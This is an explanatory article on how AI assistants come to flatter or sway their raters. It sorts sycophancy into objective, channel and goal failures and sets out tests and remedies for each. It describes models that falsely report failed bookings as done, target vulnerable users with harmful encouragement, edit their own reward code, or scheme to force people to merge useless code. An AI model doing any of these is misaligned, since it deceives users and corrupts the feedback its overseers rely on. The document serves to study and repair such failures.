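# Choosing a remedy when an AI model influences its raters: objective, channel and goal failures

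## What rater influence is and the three places it can arise

Companies train AI assistants partly on ratings of their answers. A rater is any person or system whose judgement of a model's output is used in that training: a paid annotator, a user who clicks thumbs-up, or an automated judge (usually another AI model) standing in for a person. Rater influence occurs when a model raises its ratings by flattering, persuading, misleading or changing the rater instead of by doing the task better. Its best-known symptom is sycophancy, agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction.

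Sycophancy can arise because the ratings reward the wrong thing, because the model can change the ratings, or because the model learned some other aim from correct ratings. A repair for one cause can leave the others in place, so the choice of repair depends on how ratings reach the model and where in that process the fault occurs.

### How ratings train a model

An assistant begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps that follow. Developers fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The model's final behaviour depends on which signals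 the developers include and how much weight they give each one.

Many of these signals start as preference data, which records which of two or more responses raters preferred. People cannot score every response that a model produces in reinforcement learning, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its scores instead. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward model's score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. This raises the score of a preferred response whatever the rater's reason for choosing it, whether it was correct or just agreeable.

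Agreeing with the user helps a response win comparisons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, and predicted the human choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped a response to win. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a correction that gave no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe unusually persuasive agreement.

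Reinforcement learning can then amplify a small bias in the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes reward while penalizing drift from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes toward higher reward. If an assistant starts out equally likely to endorse a false belief or correct it, and endorsement scores one point higher, the trained assistant endorses the belief 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The shift is small if the starting model almost never endorses the belief.

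Shapira and colleagues wrote false beliefs into factual questions and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the others. Training on ratings can therefore either increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which responses score higher.

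Developers can also train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to a single response, so it does not fit a method built on comparisons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which accepts ratings of single responses. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and retrained it, treating thumbs-up responses as good examples and thumbs-down responses as bad ones. Training on user ratings appeals to companies because the data is free and comes from their own customers.

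In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Small-scale user tests had not revealed the problem because the users liked the model.

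### What raters can see, and what the model knows about them

Paid annotators usually judge responses to other people's questions. They have no stake in the answer, which helps, but they may not know the subject. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a convincing endorsement of a misconception beside a helpful correction, and barred them from looking anything up. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Anonymity protects annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average. That protection weakens when annotators hold the conversation themselves, because their messages reveal information about them.

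Users know their own circumstances better than any annotator could, but they see only the chat. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulated settings, an assistant tried to book a ticket with a software tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give the assistant lower ratings when it admitted the error, and during training it learned to report bookings that had never happened or to talk the user out of the trip.

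The model has everything the user has written, and in some products a stored memory of earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues made 2% of their simulated users liable to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while it treated nearly everyone else properly. Because other AI models played the users, the experiment shows that a model can learn to target such users, but not how often real users would reward harmful encouragement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ordinary sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that rater holds the belief that needs correcting.

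An automated judge sees whatever the developer gives it, which can include a detailed guideline or tool records that a user never sees. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, notes that the reward inherits the judging model's blind spots and linguistic biases, and that the model in training can learn to pander to them. A developer who uses one judge throughout also loses the variety of a human workforce, so phrasing that sways the judge once will probably sway it again.

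### One behaviour, three failures

Agreement with a false medical belief is a well-measured case of sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. The two best performers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, still did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of those close cases. Some of this is yielding to pushback itself, since a patient who voiced doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one.

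How often models give in also depends on when the false claim is raised and who raises it. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that five open-weight models sided with a false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after the model had already answered correctly. In the second situation, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Both studies measure how models behave under pressure, but neither can identify the cause in training, which could be any of at least three faults.

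Suppose a user with a runny nose, a cough and no fever tells an assistant that the illness is bacterial and needs antibiotics. These symptoms all point to a common cold, which is viral, so antibiotics would not treat it. The assistant agrees with the user.

In an objective failure, the rating standard favours the bad response, so even an informed rater whom the model has not influenced would choose it by following the standard. For example, the guidelines might require annotators to choose the reply that would leave the user feeling most supported. A doctor working as an annotator would know that a user's medical claim was wrong, but would still have to pick the reply that agreed with it to follow the instructions.

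In a channel failure, the standard is sound, but the model changes what the rater sees, believes, feels or wants, so the recorded rating differs from the uninfluenced rating, which is the one the same standard would have produced had the model not affected the rater. Suppose the guidelines ask for accuracy, and the annotator starts with a correct but hazy idea that antibiotics do nothing for colds. The assistant's reply cites an invented study and confidently explains how to recognize a bacterial cough. The annotator believes the reply and marks it as accurate. Raters have to read a reply to judge it, so some effect on them is unavoidable. The effect is a failure when it moves the rating away from what the standard calls for.

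In a goal failure, the training feedback was right, but the model learned a different aim that matches the feedback in training but not elsewhere. Here the guidelines required accuracy, and the annotators were doctors who made no mistakes. But users in the training conversations who named their own illness were nearly always right. Agreeing with the user therefore earned the same ratings as giving the right diagnosis, and the model learned to agree. Training contained too few cases like that of the user with the cold, in which the two aims lead to different answers.

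One common case doesn't fit any of the definitions neatly. An annotator may give a wrong rating because they already believed that antibiotics cure colds, even though the standard is sound and the model hasn't changed their mind. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. For choosing a remedy, it is closest to objective failure, because shielding the annotator from the model would change nothing, but better-informed raters would help.

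### Where the distinctions come from

The idea of an objective failure comes from work on specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (*Specification gaming*, 2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The learning algorithm worked properly, but the designers had specified the wrong reward.

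The channel category goes back to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the reward a designer intends from the reward the agent receives, and study agents that interfere with the process connecting the two. An agent can alter the program that computes its reward, influence the human feedback that trains that program (feedback tampering), or corrupt the information the program receives. Their closest example to rater influence is a hypothesis that social media algorithms shift users' emotional states to generate more "likes". One of their proposed solutions scores the agent by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe course of action. That function indicates what the user would want if the agent had not manipulated them. The uninfluenced rating is the same idea applied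 to a single judgement.

Goal failure is a case of goal misgeneralization, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning and imagined a coding model that learns to seek clicks on the "merge" button, which programmers use to accept its work. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Later the model finds that it can steal money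 and bribe people to click, at which point the goal failure has produced a channel failure.

Researchers disagree about where sycophancy belongs in this scheme. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which reports experiments where models learned to edit their own reward code, classifies sycophancy as specification gaming and reserves "reward tampering" for cases where a model alters its own training process. Williams and colleagues instead describe a model's drive to influence its raters as an expression of feedback tampering. The broader categories also overlap. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as a challenge within specification gaming, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says reward tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization. It adds that a wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal can occur together.

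Sometimes we can't classify a failure without knowing how annotators would have rated the behavior. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest this may be goal misgeneralization, guessing that training had included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told its annotators to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was at fault.

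The published label therefore gives little help in choosing a remedy. It is more useful to know what an informed and uninfluenced rater would have preferred, whether the recorded ratings match that preference, and whether the model still follows it in situations that training did not cover. Each of these can be tested and points to a different remedy.

| Failure | What is broken | Remedy it suggests | What that remedy leaves untouched |
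|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The standard that raters apply, or the weight it carries among the reward signals | New guidelines, different preference data, or new reward weights | The model's power to sway whoever applies the new standard, and the chance that it learns a different aim from correct ratings |
| Channel | The link between a sound standard and the rating that training records | Decoupled feedback, collected so that the behaviour in training cannot affect its own rating, or a rater whom the model has not influenced | A bad standard, which uninfluenced raters would apply faithfully, and any aim of pleasing raters that the model has already learned |
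| Goal | What the model learned from correct feedback | An interpretability audit, which examines the model's internal computations for the learned aim, followed by targeted training against it | A faulty standard or an easily swayed rater, either of which could teach the same aim again in the next round of training |

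## Finding out which failure is present

Four tests can narrow down the cause. The first two need only saved responses and new raters. The third needs copies of the model from earlier in training, and the fourth needs a new training run, so it makes sense to run them in that order.

### Test 1: Have outside raters rescore the same responses

Testing can start with saved pairs of responses in which one reply agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. Informed raters who took no part in the conversation compare the replies under the original guidelines, without seeing the original raters' choices. If the new raters also prefer the agreeing reply, the guidelines probably favour it, which points to an objective failure. If they prefer the correction where the original raters chose the agreeing reply, the model may have swayed the original raters, which points to a channel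 failure. If both groups prefer the correction but the trained model still agrees with mistaken users, the ratings are not the obvious cause, and test 4 matters most.

Low ratings for an accurate assistant do not by themselves show what caused them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several personas. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the persona instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 59.6% for the model without a persona and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the personas or had it comment on their emails. They rated the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

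An objective failure would explain these ratings if respect and satisfaction are the wrong things to ask about. In that case, an outsider might answer the same questions the same way. A channel failure would explain them if the agreeable personas had changed what people believed. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the personas in how often people changed their opinions, which is weak evidence against a channel failure. Determining which failure is present would require outsiders to rate the same conversations.

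Models sometimes change what users believe. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version left them more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. That version also mentioned the other person less often and seldom encouraged users to consider the other side. An outsider who had heard both sides might well rate its advice differently.

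*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) offers a workable design for the test. Workers rated dialogues they had taken part in, and three outside annotators then rated each dialogue as if they were the user. Without that instruction, the annotators might differ from the workers in the standard they applied as well as in whether they took part in the dialogue.

Some preferences will also change by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged identical pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The test should therefore rely on strong preferences and have some of the original raters judge the pairs again. It should also include pairs in which raters preferred the correction. Some agreeing replies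 won by chance, so a sample containing only pairs that the agreeing reply won would show reversals no matter who rescored it.

Outside raters can be persuaded by the same text. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on mathematics problems and found that all of them tended to score wrong solutions higher when the solutions contained persuasive language. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges that handle images as well as text. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense answers with many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible. If outside raters are persuaded, they will favour the bad response and the test will wrongly indicate an objective failure. An answer key helps to prevent this, as does a second version of each reply without its arguments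 and citations. If raters favour the agreeing reply only when the arguments are included, the arguments are persuading them.

Informed outsiders also know more than the original raters, so the raters' lack of knowledge can look like the model's influence. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) was sure that a machine-learning model could not be overfitting (fitting quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere) because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly disagreed, and the participant later rated it as unreliable. An expert would reverse that rating, even though the chatbot had not misled the participant. Two outside panels can help, one of experts and one of people who know about as much as the original raters. If only the experts reverse the rating, the original raters may have lacked the knowledge to judge correctly.

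On matters of taste or feeling, the user may be right and the outsider wrong. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels with the emotions that the posts' writers reported. For broad categories of emotion, annotators demographically similar to the writer had a median recall of 100%, against 50% for other annotators, but the two groups tied on a measure that also penalizes false alarms. The test is therefore most reliable for claims that someone can check.

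Outside readers can recognize flattery even when a conversation contains no checkable claim. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire with 877 people who read conversations between a chatbot and a user. Readers gave higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to agree and flatter. But one component of the scale, how excited the chatbot seemed, was associated with favourable impressions of it, so readers may notice sycophancy and still like the excitement that comes with it.

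### Test 2: Change the guidelines and rescore

If outsiders still prefer the bad response, the next test is to change the guidelines while keeping the same raters and responses. For example, the new guidelines might put accuracy first where the old ones stressed supportiveness. If the preference reverses, the old guidelines were at fault. Otherwise, the raters probably can't apply the new ones, either because they lack the knowledge or because the bad response has persuaded them.

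Existing preference data gives some idea of how much the rating procedure matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement that the user's claim doesn't deserve. They used an automated grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

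The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was a tie. Much of the agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

The datasets differed more when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, who may simply pick the answer they like. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values, which may have led them to judge more carefully. The figure for HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written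 the request, was 3.4 points.

This contrast would fit an objective failure in Chatbot Arena, but the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and responses. Chatbot Arena's voters took part in the conversations, so a channel failure could contribute too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the valid claims also carry a risk of goal failure, because a model may learn from them that agreement earns rewards.

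Their experiment with automated judges is closer to a clean test, because it changed only the judge's instructions. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that a screening step had flagged as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Each value had one grading rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", so the objective failure was written into the rubric. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each rubric for 1,000 steps. Models trained on the rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics. That gap of 2.95 percentage points was up from 0.34 after 10 steps.

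All 20 values showed a gap in the same direction, which is good evidence that a rubric can cause an objective failure. But training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.89%, so the opposite rubrics lowered it by only about one point. Most of this model's inappropriate agreement either came from elsewhere or would have taken longer to train away. When the researchers tested 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. A kind-sounding value in a rubric is therefore not enough to diagnose an objective failure.

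### Test 3: Measure the behaviour at each stage of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from a point in its training. Developers usually have one from the end of pretraining (the base model), one from after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, and one from after training on preference data. If a checkpoint from before any training on ratings is sycophantic, the ratings can't be the original cause.

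*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on three families of open models with three benchmarks. The pushback benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects. The opinion benchmark measures how often it sides with the user's stated views, where 50% would be neutral. The advice benchmark measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a personal problem. The table gives the sycophancy scores in percent.

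| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
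| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion benchmark, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

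A company that blamed its raters for these models' sycophancy would have been mostly wrong. But the scores only show when the behaviour appeared. If a developer cleaned up the SFT data, preference training might then teach the model to agree. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the models to find out.

Another study of OLMo 3 found a larger increase. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that the models had answered correctly, then objected in 11 different ways. Preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer from 12% to 32%, an increase of 20 points, compared with 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues applied more pressure, with rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. Their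 SFT model had already given way in 60.5% of cases, which left less room for an increase.

The result also depends on which kind of agreement a benchmark measures. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already gave weight to a claim that came with the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The base models rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint did this more than its base model, and the behavior was present after SFT, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, preference training then reduced it, as Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues also found for that model.

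Yao and colleagues also show why a low rate of changed answers can mislead. They define a model's lead as log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), where p is the probability the model gives each answer. A user's claim shrinks the lead by an amount they call the push, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer 80% and the user's answer 10%. Its lead is log 8, or about 2.1, so a push of 1.5 doesn't change its answer. Another model gives the two answers 50% and 30%, for a lead of about 0.5, so the same push makes it switch. The user sways both models equally, but only the second adds to the rate of changed answers.

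Training after the base stage made the lead two to twenty times as large, so later checkpoints often looked more resistant than they were. A fair comparison uses questions on which the checkpoints are equally confident, and tests claims made with the question separately from objections made after the answer.

### Test 4: Correct the feedback, then try new situations

After a company corrects its ratings, it can retrain the model on them and test it in situations that training did not cover, where the answer that would please the user is wrong. If the model still sides with the user, the likely explanation is a goal failure.

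The correction has to come first because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a badly chosen reward can produce failures that look like goal misgeneralization. If a model trained on flawed ratings flatters people in new situations, it may just be doing what earned high ratings in training.

Good test questions come in several versions. In one, the user states a false belief. In another, the user states no belief, which shows whether the model can answer correctly without that influence. In a third, the user states a true belief, which shows whether the model has learned to contradict everyone.

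Varying how much the user seems to want agreement also helps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a set of 3,298 test messages to do this. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Ignorance of the facts would not easily explain this difference. The models appear to respond to what the user wants to hear, though they could have learned to do so from ratings or by imitating polite people.

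If the company restarts training from the SFT checkpoint instead of continuing from its current model, it rules out flattery left over from the old ratings. Any flattery in the new model must then come from the corrected ratings or from an earlier stage, and testing the SFT checkpoint shows which.

### A worked example

This example returns to the user who wants antibiotics for a cold. All the numbers in it are invented.

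A company asks an assistant's users to pick the more accurate of two replies, and trains the assistant on their choices. Users who hold a false medical belief pick the reply that agrees with them 64% of the time. The company then shows the same pairs to other raters.

| Raters (invented figures) | Guideline | Chose the agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the conversation | Pick the more accurate reply | 64% |
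| Outside laypeople | Same | 52% |
| Outside laypeople, with arguments and citations removed from the replies | Same | 35% |
| Doctors with reference works | Same | 12% |
| Doctors with reference works | Pick the more accurate reply, and reject any that leaves a false medical claim uncorrected | 9% |

The doctors reverse the users' preference under the same guideline, and a stricter guideline hardly changes their choices, so the objective is mostly sound. A channel failure explains only part of the reversal. Removing the arguments lowers the laypeople's figure by 17 points, which is a rough measure of how much the text persuades them. The remaining 23-point gap between laypeople and doctors is mostly due to missing knowledge, so shielding laypeople from the model would not close it.

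Another 12 points separate the users from the outside laypeople. This difference could come from something the model did earlier in the conversation, or from users' attachment to their own beliefs. The company could distinguish these causes by asking users what they believe before the conversation starts.

Next, the company tests its checkpoints. It also retrains the SFT checkpoint on the doctors' choices and tries every version on tax questions, which the doctors never rated.

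| Model (invented figures) | Agrees with false medical beliefs | Agrees with false beliefs about tax |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15% | 10% |
| After training on users' choices | 45% | 35% |
| After training on doctors' choices instead | 9% | 27% |

All three versions answer 95% of the tax questions correctly when the user states no belief. In medicine, training on users' choices raised false agreement by 30 percentage points, and training on doctors' choices did not raise it. But on tax, false agreement rose from 10% to 27% even with training on doctors' choices. The doctor-trained version seems to have learned to correct medical errors and otherwise agree, perhaps because most users in the training conversations were right. That is a goal failure, and adding more doctors as raters would not fix it. The company needs knowledgeable raters for medicine and training cases in which users are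 wrong about other subjects.

### Causes outside the three failures

A model can learn to agree from the text it imitates, before anyone rates its answers. This case is not an objective, channel or goal failure as defined, because all three definitions concern ratings. It is closest to an objective failure, because the training examples favour the bad response. But new rating guidelines would not remove it, though choosing or rewriting the examples might.

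Yang and colleagues searched for such examples with a technique that auditors also use, scoring training data on how strongly it activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy. SFT examples scored about as high on average as preference examples in two of the three model families, and somewhat lower in OLMo 3. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. These scores suggest, but do not prove, where the behaviour came from. Other AI models wrote much of the SFT data, and they had been through preference training themselves. Raters may therefore have influenced the studied models indirectly, by shaping the models they imitated.

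Personal context can also increase inappropriate agreement. Many assistants place a profile of the user or earlier conversations before the current question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user directly before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. It rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.87 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question.

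The same trained model answered with and without the profile, so the profile triggers the behaviour, although training made the model sensitive to such information. The tests are therefore worth running with the assistant's memory both on and off. If the problem appears mainly with memory on, the company can withhold profiles from factual questions before it retrains anything. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the fictional users had clearer preferences than real people do.

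The source that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 is harder to spot. OLMo 3's preference training used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. For about half of the data, the developers labelled responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and those from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without a rater choosing between them. The large model gave better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pushback.

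Almost nothing in the data showed this. Only 11 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a user who was wrong in any of them. When only one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Yet training with the large model's responses labelled as preferred produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels produced a rate of 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

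Tests 1 and 2 would probably have found nothing wrong with this data. By elimination, this looks like a goal failure, since the feedback was mostly right and the model learned something else from it. But the model picked up a trait of the model that wrote the preferred responses, rather than confusing pleasing people with being right because the two went together in training.

### Is there a fact about which failure it is?

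Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thinks it is often a mistake to sort failures into outer misalignment, where the training signal is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the model learns the wrong aim from the signal. The objection applies equally to the newer distinction between objective and goal failures.

Shah quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers about a system much like the coding model that Shah and colleagues had imagined, which earns a reward when programmers merge its changes. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After release, the system forces people to spend all day merging useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the system had planned this during training and had written useful code only to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that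 inner misalignment. But the second story only adds detail to the first, so anyone sure that the second is inner misalignment can't also be sure that the first is outer.

Which failure is present depends on what the reward would have been in a situation that never arose in training, so nothing that happened in training determines the answer. If the reward stands for a programmer's judgement of whether the code is useful, the system learned the wrong goal. If it stands for whatever makes a programmer click "merge", the system is still earning its reward, and the reward itself was wrong.

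The uninfluenced rating has the same weakness, because nobody gave it either. Someone has to decide who the imagined rater is and how much they know. The choice matters because, in the worked example, laypeople narrowly preferred the agreeing replies while doctors overwhelmingly rejected them. The uninfluenced rating also had no effect on the model, so it is an odd basis for explaining what the model learned.

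Shah considers judging only the feedback that the model received. This avoids speculation about situations that never came up, but someone still has to define good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful code, the scheming system received it. If the code must also be written for the right reasons, the feedback was bad, because it rewarded a trick. Identifying the main cause is not much easier, since slightly wrong feedback and poor generalization often combine.

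*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical example of such a combination. In its mathematical model, the root cause of sycophancy is two conditions together: the feedback is biased or imperfect, and the AI system misunderstands what the feedback means, so it can't tell approval from accuracy.

Shah would rather use these ideas to plan training than to classify failures. Developers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the model misbehaves.

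### Reading a diagnosis as a prediction

A diagnosis can be a prediction about which intervention will work. Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent a failure. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the rewards were at fault, but if the failure would have persisted despite large changes to the rewards, the fault lay in how the model generalizes. Ngo puts reward tampering, which he says could include manipulating human supervisors, in a separate category that is close to a channel failure.

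This reply answers much of Shah's objection. A company doesn't need to know what a programmer's reward stood for if it can change the reward, retrain and measure the result. Mixed causes are also less of a problem. If sycophancy requires both conditions Xu and colleagues describe, removing either should help, and the company can start with the cheaper repair.

OLMo 3 is a hard test for the reply. If a few bad examples had caused its sycophancy, removing them should have reduced it. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples, using a method that had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour in earlier work, but the sycophancy did not decrease. If the fault lay in how the model generalizes, large changes to the labels should have made little difference, but swapping them nearly eliminated the sycophancy. Swapping is not a usable repair because it trains the model to prefer a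 much weaker model's answers.

A more practical change was to have an AI judge choose between responses from many different models. Training on that half of the data alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Neither an objective nor a goal diagnosis would have led to this repair. A useful diagnosis therefore has to predict the effect of a particular change to a particular stage of training, and the three labels only help in choosing which changes to try first.

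A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. In Naveed and Fain's benchmark, an instruction to put accuracy first made the model far more accurate under pressure without retraining, but this did not show which part of training was at fault. A better check is to predict where a repair should fail as well as where it should work. The company in the worked example could have predicted that doctors' ratings would fix the medical answers but leave most of the false agreement about tax. If the tax answers had improved just as much, the company would have had no reason to suspect a goal failure.

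## Repairing the objective: guidelines, data and reward weights

If informed raters prefer the agreeing reply even when the model has not influenced them, the developer has to change what training rewards. This can mean changing the guidelines raters follow, the ratings and example responses in the training data, or the reward that training computes from them. New guidelines are the easiest to try, but they do nothing if raters cannot apply them or if other signals outweigh the ratings.

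### Guidelines: what raters should reward

Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. Anthropic wrote a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for the model to read. Anthropic wants Claude's standards of honesty to be "substantially higher" than many common views of ethics require, according to a line the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

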